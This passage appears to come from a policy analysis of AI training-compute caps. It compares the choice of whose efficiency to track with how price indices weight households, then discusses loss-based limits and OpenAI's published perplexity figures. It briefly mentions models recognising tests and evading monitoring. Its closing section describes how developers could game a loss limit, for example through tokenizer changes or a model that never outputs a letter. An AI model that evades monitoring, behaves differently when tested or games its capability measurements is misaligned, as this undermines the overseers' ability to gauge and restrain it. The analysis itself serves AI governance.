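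If the guess about o1 is roughly right, a regulator who relied on the lag would have ranked the two companies in the wrong order. This may not be unusual. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while GPT-5 scored 150 with a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much.

Some of this apparent efficiency comes from distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its models' outputs. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A follower with a short lag may therefore have fallen further behind without a strong model to learn from.

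Distillation has limits, though. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of hard science questions, but the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of how open developers keep up but matters less as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

The timing of releases also adds error. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and its lag grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. Moonshot's methods needn't have become less efficient in that time. Raschka notes that leading laboratories may also reach a score with an internal model months before they release anything. In that case the true lag is longer than the public one.

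Estimating efficiency therefore requires the training compute of both models, and a regulator that has those figures can compare efficiency directly. The lag is still useful as a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread.

### The case for and against typical practice

The case for this reference is mostly practical. A regulator could work largely from released models, and outsiders could repeat the tests and dispute the compute estimates. A single company's breakthrough would not lower the cap for everyone else. At least half of the developers in the population could reach the target if they could afford to use the whole cap. In the earlier worked example, a cap that tracked the leader held the median developer to a sixth of the target.

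Outsiders could check the index only as far as developers disclose the data behind it, and compute figures for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, for example, are missing. Legally requiring developers to report training compute would solve most of this problem without revealing their methods.

The objection is that the most efficient developers can still exceed the target, and the index does not show by how much. If the leader in the five-developer example doubled its efficiency from 30 to 60, the median would still be 5 and the cap would still be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the leader could reach twelve times the target instead of six. A regulator worried about a single catastrophic model would want the cap to fall in that case.

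Adding a safety margin doesn't really solve this problem. The regulator would need a margin of 6 to hold the original leader to the target, which amounts to tracking the leader, and it would have to know the leader's private efficiency to choose that margin. A smaller margin is a reasonable compromise if the gap is known to be small, but the estimates from Mertens and colleagues are too uncertain to establish that.

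Typical practice may be more useful to a regulator as a measure of how many developers could evade the cap. Barnett warns that rising efficiency will eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, and perhaps one day on a single consumer chip. The most efficient developer determines when that first becomes possible. Once the median developer can do it too, lowering the cap further would achieve little, because officials could not find most of the runs that broke it.

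## How price indices choose whose spending counts

Economists who measure inflation also have to choose whose spending to track. Governments raise pensions and tax brackets in line with consumer prices, but inflation differs between households because they buy different things. Higher medical prices, for example, affect the elderly more than the young. To publish a single inflation rate, a statistical agency has to decide which households to include and how much each should count. A regulator who tracks more than one AI developer has to make the same two decisions for developers, and a century of price statistics gives some idea of how much each can matter.

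### Two indices for two populations

A consumer price index (CPI) measures how the cost of a representative basket of goods and services changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two main versions. The CPI-W covers urban wage earners and clerical workers. A household belongs to this group if it gets more than half its income from clerical or wage work and at least one member worked for 37 weeks or more in the past year. About 30% of Americans live in such households. The CPI-U covers almost everyone in urban and metropolitan areas, or over 90% of the population. According to the Bureau's methods handbook, *Consumer Price Index*, the CPI-W leaves out salaried professionals, part-time workers, the self-employed, the unemployed and households with nobody in the labour force, such as retired people's.

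The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes both the CPI-W and the CPI-U for largely political reasons, according to *Why does BLS provide both the CPI-W and CPI-U?* (Reed and Stewart, 2014). Until 1977 the bureau tracked only the spending of wage earners and clerical workers. A 1961 review led by the economist George Stigler recommended covering more people. In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to the CPI, so the index began to determine the income of many people whose spending it did not measure. In April 1974 the bureau announced that it would switch to an index covering a broader population. Some union leaders and members of Congress objected, fearing that the new index would no longer reflect the spending of low- and middle-income workers. Congress paid for the bureau to publish both indices for at least three years from 1978, and the bureau has continued to do so.

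The bureau at first collected separate price samples for the two groups, but it stopped after 1980 because its budget shrank and the two indices had moved closely together. It now uses the same prices for both indices and changes only the weights, weighting each type of spending by its share of that group's budget.

Each law specifies which index it uses. Social Security still follows the CPI-W. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026), nearly 72 million people will get the increase in January. Many of them are pensioners, so their benefits depend on an index that excludes households living on pensions. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), an expert review of US price statistics, calls this arrangement "curious". It lists the poverty thresholds, food stamps, low-income housing and help with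 heating bills among the programmes that used the CPI-U at the time.

Federal tax brackets also followed the CPI-U until Congress moved them to a third index, the chained CPI, in 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index* explains that the chained CPI covers the same population as the CPI-U but accounts for people substituting one product for another when prices change. If pork becomes more expensive and beef does not, some people buy more beef, so their cost of living rises by less than the price of a fixed basket.

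The two older indices, the CPI-U and the CPI-W, have stayed close. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for August, the CPI-U was 334.980 and the CPI-W was 328.481, where 100 is the average for 1982–84. Over more than four decades, they have diverged by 2%, or about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Part of this small difference arose because the bureau measured the cost of home ownership differently in the two indices between 1983 and 1985. The National Research Council reports that the CPI-U rose 18.2% from 1982 to 1987 while the CPI-W rose 16.5%, which means much of the gap had opened by 1987. Someone who compared the two totals without knowing about the difference in method would overestimate how much the choice of population mattered.

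An index for a more distinctive group can diverge further. Between 1990 and 1995 the bureau's experimental index for people over 62 rose 15.9%, compared with 14.7% for the CPI-U and 14.1% for the CPI-W, mainly because older people spend more on medical care. The CPI-W population lies within the CPI-U population, which helps explain why those two indices rarely diverge. A regulator choosing between, say, all developers and those with frontier-sized budgets might find that efficiency differs more between the two groups.

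The 1974 dispute also suggests that a reference is hard to remove once people depend on it. If a regulator started with a convenient reference and planned to replace it later, the developers who benefited from that reference could put up similar resistance.

### Counting dollars or households

Suppose one household spends $90,000 a year and its costs rise by 2%, while another spends $10,000 and its costs rise by 6%. Inflation is 2.4% if every dollar counts equally and 4% if every household does. Economists call the first average plutocratic and the second democratic. Kokoski (2000), in *Alternative CPI aggregations*, describes them as "one dollar, one vote" and "one household-one vote".

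Let household *h* spend x_h and face inflation of π_h. If there are H households and they spend X in total, then:

plutocratic inflation = Σ (x_h / X) × π_h

democratic inflation = (1/H) × Σ π_h

Official price indices are plutocratic, meaning that households that spend more count for more, although the agencies that produce them don't calculate individual households' inflation rates. They work out what share of all consumer spending goes on each category, such as rent or bread, and use those shares as weights when averaging the price changes.

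The economist S. Prais showed in 1958 that this standard method gives the same answer as the plutocratic formula. If a household is responsible for 1% of all spending, its buying habits make up 1% of the index. This happens whether or not anyone intends it, because the agency adds up everyone's spending before calculating the shares it uses as weights.

The household that such an index represents best is fairly well off. In 1974 the economist John Muellbauer found that the British household whose budget was most like the weights in the official index was at the 71st percentile of household spending. *Whose Inflation?* (Ley 2005) reports this result and a later estimate by Angus Deaton, who put the corresponding American household at the 75th percentile in 1990. The economics blog Econbrowser compares choosing the weights to choosing between mean and median income, since high earners pull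 the mean above what the household in the middle earns.

Muellbauer proposed a way to compromise between the two, giving each household a weight proportional to x_h^(1−θ), where x_h is the household's spending and θ, from 0 to 1, expresses how much the user of the index dislikes inequality. At 0 the index is plutocratic and at 1 it is democratic. At one half, the weights are proportional to the square root of spending. The richer household in the example would then count three times as much as the poorer one instead of nine times, and inflation would be 3%.

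### What makes the two averages differ

The plutocratic gap is plutocratic inflation minus democratic inflation. Ley showed that it depends on how unequal spending is and on whose favourite goods are becoming dearer:

plutocratic gap = ζ × N × cov(β_i, I_i)

Here ζ measures inequality as the squared ratio of the standard deviation of household spending to its mean. N is the number of goods. For each good *i*, β_i describes how its share of the budget changes as households spend more, so it is positive for luxuries and negative for necessities. I_i is the good's current price divided by its starting price. The covariance, cov, is positive if luxuries are rising in price faster than necessities and negative if the reverse is true.

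Because the terms multiply, the gap disappears if any of them is zero. This happens if all households spend the same amount, if rich and poor households divide their budgets the same way, or if all prices rise at the same rate.

In Spain in 1993, ζ was 0.496 and the rest of the formula came to 0.212 percentage points, which gives a gap of 0.105 points. The next year the rest of the formula fell to −0.161 and the gap to −0.080. Ley used the same household budget survey for both years, so the change of sign came entirely from prices. A long-run average can hide such swings. Izquierdo, Ley and Ruiz-Castillo (2003), in *The Plutocratic Gap in the CPI*, found that the Spanish gap averaged 0.055 points a year between 1992 and 1997, while its absolute value averaged 0.090 points.

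The gap is usually small when inflation is low, but it can become very large when prices rise quickly and unevenly. The next table shows some of the estimates Ley collected from earlier research.

| Country and period | Yearly inflation | Plutocratic gap, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1991–98 | 2.5–7.0% | −0.08 to +0.15 |
| United States, 1972–80 | 3.3–13.5% | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Israel, 1981–86 | 20–374% | −1.7 to +6.3 |
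| Argentina, 1989–91 | 220–10,781% | +2.3 to +663 |

These estimates probably understate the gaps, because most of the researchers had to group goods into a few broad categories. Averaging the prices of cheap and expensive food, for instance, hides differences between the households that buy each.

### How much democratic weighting changes US inflation

*Democratic Aggregation* (Martin 2022) gives the most detailed recent estimate for the United States of how weighting households equally changes measured inflation. Martin, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, calculated an inflation rate for each household in the government's spending survey and averaged the rates with equal weights. From December 2002 to June 2021, this democratic weighting raised annual inflation by 0.08 percentage points in the CPI-U and 0.19 points in the chained CPI. Households that spent less tended to experience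 slightly higher inflation.

Most of the larger figure seems to be an artefact of the chained CPI's use of spending from individual months, because few households buy a car in any given month. Suppose every household spends $2,000 a month on other things and has a 1% chance of buying a car for $30,000 in a given month. Cars then account for 13% of all spending. But they account for less than 1% of the average household's monthly budget when each household's budget shares are weighted equally, because the household that buys a car counts no more than each of the 99 that don't. Car owners use their cars every month, so the democratic index gives too little weight to cars and too much to regular expenses such as rent.

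Martin reduced this distortion by sorting households into five groups by yearly spending and giving each group equal weight. The gap for the chained index fell from 0.19 to 0.04 points, but for the CPI-U, which already used longer periods, it fell only from 0.08 to 0.07.

A laboratory's spending on compute can be uneven, with one huge training run followed by a year of small experiments. If a regulator weighted developers by the compute they used in a single quarter, the index could jump because one company had started a large run, even if nobody's methods had improved. Averaging compute over several years would prevent most of these jumps, but the weights would then be slow to reflect a new competitor.

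A small gap between the democratic and plutocratic indices can also hide large differences between households. Martin estimated that inflation over the two years to December 2019 averaged about 4.2% with either kind of weighting, but ranged from about −5% to 25% for individual households. Kokoski found that the democratic index rose only about 0.05 points a year faster than the plutocratic one between 1987 and 1997. Yet according to the National Research Council, inflation was 1.6 points a year higher for the bottom fifth of households than for the top fifth from 1988 to 1990, and 0.9 points lower from 1990 to 1995.

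Kokoski also simulated more extreme price changes, in which only necessities became more expensive. The democratic index exceeded the plutocratic one by about one index point for every 10% increase in the price of necessities.

All these estimates have the weakness of assuming that everyone pays the same price for items in the same category, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices from shops, not households. The official category for men's suits includes both expensive tailors and discount stores. Martin expects better data to widen the gap, because research on groceries and similar goods has found that poorer households face higher inflation within categories. But Broda and Romalis, whose study Econbrowser discusses, found that in an earlier period cheap Chinese imports had helped to keep inflation lower for the poorest tenth of Americans than for the richest. The direction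 of the gap may depend on the period.

### Choosing by purpose

Economic theory does not establish which average is right. Kokoski notes that the choice rests on assumptions about whose welfare matters and how much. The National Research Council therefore recommends choosing the average according to what the index is for.

The council favours plutocratic weights for adjusting total consumer spending for inflation, as in calculations of economic growth, because the total consists of dollars and each dollar should count equally. It thinks these weights are probably better for the tax system too. For most other purposes, including measuring changes in typical incomes and adjusting public benefits, it prefers democratic weights. The official index roughly reflects the spending of a household richer than three-quarters of the population, and few people would deliberately base pensions on such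 a household.

Ley also argues that when the prices of necessities rise fastest, a plutocratic index understates inflation for the poor, so benefits tied to it rise too little when poor households most need the money. When luxury prices rise faster, the same benefits rise more than necessary. These errors may cancel out over many years, but that does little to help a family that can't pay for food this winter.

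A country can avoid the choice by publishing several indices. Hong Kong has separate ones for three income groups. In 2000, prices fell by 2.8% for the bottom half of the population but by 4.5% for the richest group covered. India has four indices for different types of worker and household, and in January 2001 their yearly inflation rates ranged from −2.0% to 5.8%. Prais worried that more than one official number would confuse people. Ley thinks the right choice depends on the country, and that a single plutocratic index becomes harder to defend as inequality grows and as buying habits and price changes vary more.

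### The same choice for developers

Price indices measure change, not level, so the closest equivalent is an efficiency index that starts at 1 and rises as developers improve. In a simple example, five hypothetical developers all begin with an efficiency of 1, and each keeps a constant share of total training compute and a constant yearly gain.

| Developer | Share of training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency |
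|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4-fold |
| B | 25% | 3-fold |
| C | 15% | 3-fold |
| D | 7% | 2-fold |
| E | 3% | 1.5-fold |

A plutocratic index weights each developer by its compute, which gives an average yearly gain of 3.4-fold. A democratic index weights all five equally, which gives 2.7-fold. The median is 3-fold and the maximum is 4-fold. The next table shows how a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP changes if the regulator divides it by the chosen figure every year. The last two columns give the maximum effective compute that A and E could reach, as a multiple of the starting cap.

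| Index tracks | Yearly gain | Cap after three years | Developer A | Developer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 | 0.05 |
| Compute-weighted mean | 3.4 | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Median | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| Equal-weight mean | 2.7 | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 | 0.17 |

The loosest cap is more than three times the strictest, and none of the four comes close to suiting both A and E. Muellbauer's compromise also works here, with weights based on the square root of compute giving a 3.1-fold yearly gain and a cap of 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

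A simpler version of Ley's formula explains the difference between the two means:

compute-weighted mean − equal-weight mean = inequality in compute × advantage of size

Inequality in compute, measured in the same way as ζ, is about 0.70 here. The advantage of size is the slope of a line fitted to the five developers, with yearly gain on one axis and compute relative to the average on the other. The slope is 0.97, so a developer with twice the average compute improves by about one more multiple a year than one with average compute. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.97 gives the difference of 0.68 between the means. Expressed as a difference in inflation rates, that is 68 percentage points a year, more than 800 times Martin's estimate for the CPI-U. Compute in this example is only somewhat more unequal than spending in Spain, so the difference is this large because the developers' growth rates are so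 far apart.

If small developers improved fastest, the sign would change, as it did in Spain. With the list of gains reversed, so that A improves 1.5-fold a year and E fourfold, the median, the equal-weight mean and the maximum stay the same, because they ignore who made each gain. The compute-weighted mean falls to 2.0-fold, giving a cap of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. This is now the loosest of the four caps, and E could reach almost eight times the original limit. A regulator therefore cannot assume that compute weights always produce a strict cap.

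### Which average, and how often

After choosing the weights, the regulator also has to choose how to average. The means above are arithmetic. A geometric mean, which multiplies the gains together and takes a root, gives less influence to very large gains. In Martin's price data, switching from a geometric to an arithmetic mean raised the democratic version of the chained index by only about 0.03 percentage points a year. For the five developers, switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean with equal weights lowers the average gain from 2.7-fold to 2.55-fold a year and raises the cap after three years from 5.1 × 10^23 to 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

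An arithmetic mean also makes the cap depend on how often the regulator revises it. If the regulator waits three years and then averages each developer's total gain, which is 64-fold for A and about 3.4-fold for E, the index with equal weights is 25.9 and the cap is 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Annual revisions would have produced a cap of 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A geometric mean with fixed weights gives the same result on either schedule, so it is probably the better choice for efficiency, since efficiency gains compound.

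Out-of-date weights can also distort an index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now updates the weights in the CPI-U and CPI-W every year, but it needs time to process the spending survey, so the 2023 indices used spending from 2021. A two-year delay does little harm when household budgets change slowly. But an AI developer that barely existed two years ago could be among the largest today, and a compute-weighted index with the same delay would give it almost no weight.

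The chained CPI uses more recent spending, but the bureau revises it for up to a year after publication. The bureau treats the other two as final when it issues them, because revisions would be costly for people who have already used the figures to set pensions or rents. A training cap should probably be final too, because lowering it retroactively could make a run that a developer had already finished illegal.

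### Where the comparison holds

The council's advice to start from the purpose applies to a cap. Compute weights suit a regulator who cares about total effective compute, which might make sense if the harm came from the overall amount of AI capability in the economy. In the first year of the example, if each developer keeps using the same amount of compute, the five developers' total effective compute grows 3.4-fold, exactly the compute-weighted mean. Dividing everyone's compute by 3.4 would bring the total back to where it started.

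A cap limits each model separately. If it binds all five developers, their largest runs will be the same size, so an average of those models' capability should weight each developer equally. Compute shares from before the cap reflect differences in spending per run, which the cap has removed. They would still give some indication of how many models each developer can afford to train.

Ley's point about timing also applies to a compute-weighted cap, which falls faster than small developers can improve when large developers pull ahead. In the first version of the example, E could reach only 9% of the original limit after three years. That is unfair to E, but a regulator whose main purpose is to restrain A may accept it.

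### Where it fails

Price indices are averages because their users want to know about typical or total experience. A 25% rise in one household's costs does not endanger other households, but one developer exceeding a safe limit might endanger others. A cap meant to prevent that must track the maximum efficiency among developers. Weighting developers by size cannot guarantee this, since the fastest-improving one may be small. Price indices sometimes exclude unusual households instead. Ley notes that the British index left out the top 4% of households by income, along with pensioners who relied mainly on state benefits. Such exclusions make an index more typical, but excluding an unusually efficient developer could remove the one that matters most.

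Statistical agencies also have a practical reason to use plutocratic price indices. They need only price changes and total spending by category, from which Prais's result lets them calculate the spending-weighted average of household inflation rates without measuring each household's rate. A democratic index requires a separate budget for every household in the survey. In 2002 the National Research Council found that every national agency in the world used the plutocratic method, and saw this as a sign of how hard the alternative was. An AI regulator has no similar shortcut because it must know each developer's efficiency to calculate either mean, so the popularity of spending weights is not an argument for compute weights.

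A single household also cannot noticeably change the CPI by altering or misreporting what it buys, because it is one among millions. Developer A, by contrast, accounts for half the weight in a compute-weighted index. If it reported a threefold yearly gain instead of its true fourfold gain, the cap after three years would be 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10^23, and A's true efficiency would let it reach the equivalent of 2.7 times the original limit. The median would not change, because A's reported gain would still be at least as large as B's and C's.

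Training efficiency differs far more between developers than inflation does between households. In Martin's data, after two years of inflation, the worst-affected household's costs relative to their starting level were about 1.3 times the least-affected household's. In the example, A gains a sevenfold advantage over E in two years. The example is invented, but Mertens and colleagues estimated gaps of up to 61-fold between developers, which suggests it is plausible. Statisticians can defend a single CPI partly because the choice of weights usually changes measured inflation by only a fraction of a percentage point. By Ley's test, a single index becomes less suitable as the differences behind it grow, which is a strong reason not to use any single average for training efficiency.

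## Giving each developer its own limit

A common cap cannot hold developers of different efficiency to the same capability. A regulator could instead divide the target by each developer's own efficiency:

developer's cap = A / e

effective compute = (A / e) × e = A

Each developer's efficiency cancels out, so every developer can reach the target, none can exceed it, and nobody has to choose whose efficiency the cap should track. In the earlier worked example, the leading laboratory could use 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the user of the best public recipe 10^24, the median developer 2 × 10^24 and the laggard 5 × 10^24. The laggard would get 15 times as much compute as the leader.

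The regulator would have to measure every developer's efficiency, though, and any error would make that developer's cap too high or too low. If the leading laboratory persuaded officials that its efficiency was 15 instead of 30, its cap would double and it could reach twice the target. Every developer would gain by understating its efficiency, whereas under a common cap only those who can move the index do. Each developer would also lose compute whenever it reported an improvement, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

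One figure per company might not be enough either, because efficiency varies so much between a company's own models. If the regulator based a company's cap on an average efficiency of 10, but the company's best method had an efficiency of 30, the company's next large run could reach three times the target.

Separate caps make secrets easier to keep. Each developer needs to know only its own cap, so the regulator never has to publish the figures that would let rivals calculate one another's efficiency. But if the caps stay private, no company can check whether its rivals got the same treatment.

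### Limiting the trained model instead

A regulator can limit how well a trained model may do on a test, without needing to know how much compute the developer used or how efficient it was. A developer that doubles its efficiency will reach the limit with half as much compute, and must stop there.

Pretraining loss is a convenient result to limit because a developer can track it during a run and stop in time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 1.39 if it is 25%. The model's loss is the average over every token in the test text.

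This partly answers Scher and colleagues' objection that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, because a developer can see the loss as training proceeds. Predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do is much harder.

### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

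OpenAI tested the base models, before any later training, on a fixed sample of its internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 37% each time. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of 47%.

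In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

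Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its data for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. He also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from post-training.

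### Faster research or delayed research

The acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the methods developed in the meantime and used its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

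A rough calculation supports gw. If loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then for loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor of effective compute must be raised to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing twelvefold a year before 2026, in line with the industry estimates given earlier, it would now have to be growing about 36-million-fold a year. If it had only been doubling, it would now be growing 128-fold a year, which is at least conceivable for a company catching up after a delay. So OpenAI's pretraining was probably advancing unusually slowly before 2026.

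Anthropic's figures, published in December, also support this but are consistent with a wider acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Indices that combine many benchmarks show no matching break in the trend. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes, which would explain why OpenAI's scores kept rising during the years when its loss was flat. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

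OpenAI's figures would be hard to use in an efficiency index whichever explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, because without those compute figures outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs. An index tied to OpenAI would also have suddenly cut the cap for every other developer because one company was catching up.

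A limit on loss avoids both problems. The cause of the acceleration affects only how soon developers reach the limit. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, but nearly three years at the earlier one.

### The common limits proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity (the exponential of loss) and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Later limits would work the same way.

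He expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, equivalent to a probability of about 50% for the correct token. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well by then, as models become better at recognising tests.

Nobody has much experience to guide the choice of level. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins. Choosing a target for effective compute involves the same uncertainty, so this isn't a reason to prefer a compute cap.

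OpenAI has not yet turned the idea into a rule. Several of its staff quickly told critics that they were not making a specific proposal. Sam Altman, the chief executive, endorsed the idea and linked it to the White House Accord, under which leading AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards. Altman and Brockman then published an essay on 30 November disclosing that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The Rupture Brief notes that neither that essay nor Pachocki's provides for outside checks.

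### Comparing loss between laboratories

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict, so a loss of 0.8 at one company need not mean the same as 0.8 at the other. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even that comparison is probably rough, because the same improvement may reduce loss by different amounts on different text.

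The tokenizer causes another difference. David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That gives them a lower average loss per token for the same skill at prediction.

Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, and each model's losses on all the tokens add up to 1,800. The first developer's tokenizer splits the passage into 2,000 tokens, so the average loss is 0.90. The second developer's tokenizer splits it into 2,500, so the average is 0.72. A limit of 0.75 would stop the second developer but not the first.

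The correction is to divide the total loss by the number of characters in the passage instead of the number of tokens. OpenAI's staff said this was not hard. Manheim accepts that the proposal allows the correction, but objects that other people should not have to explain why a rule needs correcting to be fair.

Training data is a harder problem, which is why Patel and Han compared their recipes on benchmarks instead of loss. A company that trains mainly on code will probably do better on a code test than an equally capable company that trains mainly on prose. Ord raised the same objection to OpenAI's figures, since recent models train on more code than older ones did.

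The choice of test text may matter less than one would fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and miscellaneous text. Losses on the three groups correlated strongly, and the main result was about the same whichever group Ivanov used. Individual datasets sometimes agreed less well, so a regulator should use a broad mixture of text.

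The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks an outside body could build a shared test fairly easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this one of the lesser obstacles in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. That seems right for a single round of testing. Ivanov used only text that appeared after the models' training data ended, and an official body could do the same.

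It would be more work over several years, because text that is new today will be in somebody's training data next year. The body would have to replace the text and run some models on both the old and new versions to keep the scale consistent. A mistake in linking the two scales would loosen or tighten every developer's limit.

### Gains from later training

Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan's figures, as oaoage reports them, compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

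| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. That is roughly 16 to 19 months of progress, based on Epoch AI's estimates that the leading score rises by 14 points a year (given earlier) or 16.6 (cited by Ivanov). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

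A loss limit can even block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. With a limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have trained o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He would combine loss with other measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

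Ivanov estimated how much a loss limit would leave unrestrained. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted an equation that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = constant + (coefficient × loss) + (6.9 × years)

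The last term, the rise in scores among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. If the result carries over to closed laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over. A laboratory that could no longer improve its base models would move researchers and chips to post-training, which might then advance faster than 6.9 points a year. Post-training could also advance more slowly, because some open developers learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, and a limit would hold back the base models behind those too. It may also eventually need better base models to keep improving.

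Larsen and colleagues think it's plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable systems. If so, a limit on pretraining would come too late to prevent the development that worries them most.

To hold the finished model's capability steady as post-training improved, a regulator would have to keep adjusting the loss limit to allow only weaker and weaker base models. The regulator would again have to choose whose post-training to track, because that determines how fast the limit should change. An adjustment based on the average open-weight model would be too small for a laboratory that gained 22 points at the same loss.

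The regulator could try to limit post-training separately. A cap on the compute used for reinforcement learning would weaken as methods improved, just like a cap on pretraining compute, and would need its own index. A limit on the finished model's benchmark scores would not need an index, but a reasoning model's score depends on how much it may write before it answers, so the rule would have to set the same allowance for every model. Officials would also learn the score only after training, which may be acceptable for a limit on releasing the model but is late for a limit on creating it.

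### Cheating by scoring badly

Developers normally want their models to do well on tests. Under a limit they would want a poor score, so the usual safeguards against cheating are not enough. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on that token would be infinite and it would comply with any limit.

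Anyone who looked at the model would notice that trick, but a company could use less obvious ones. It might train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, perhaps for a legitimate reason. It might also change its tokenizer, or add training data that makes its models worse at predicting the test text in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell which of these count as cheating.

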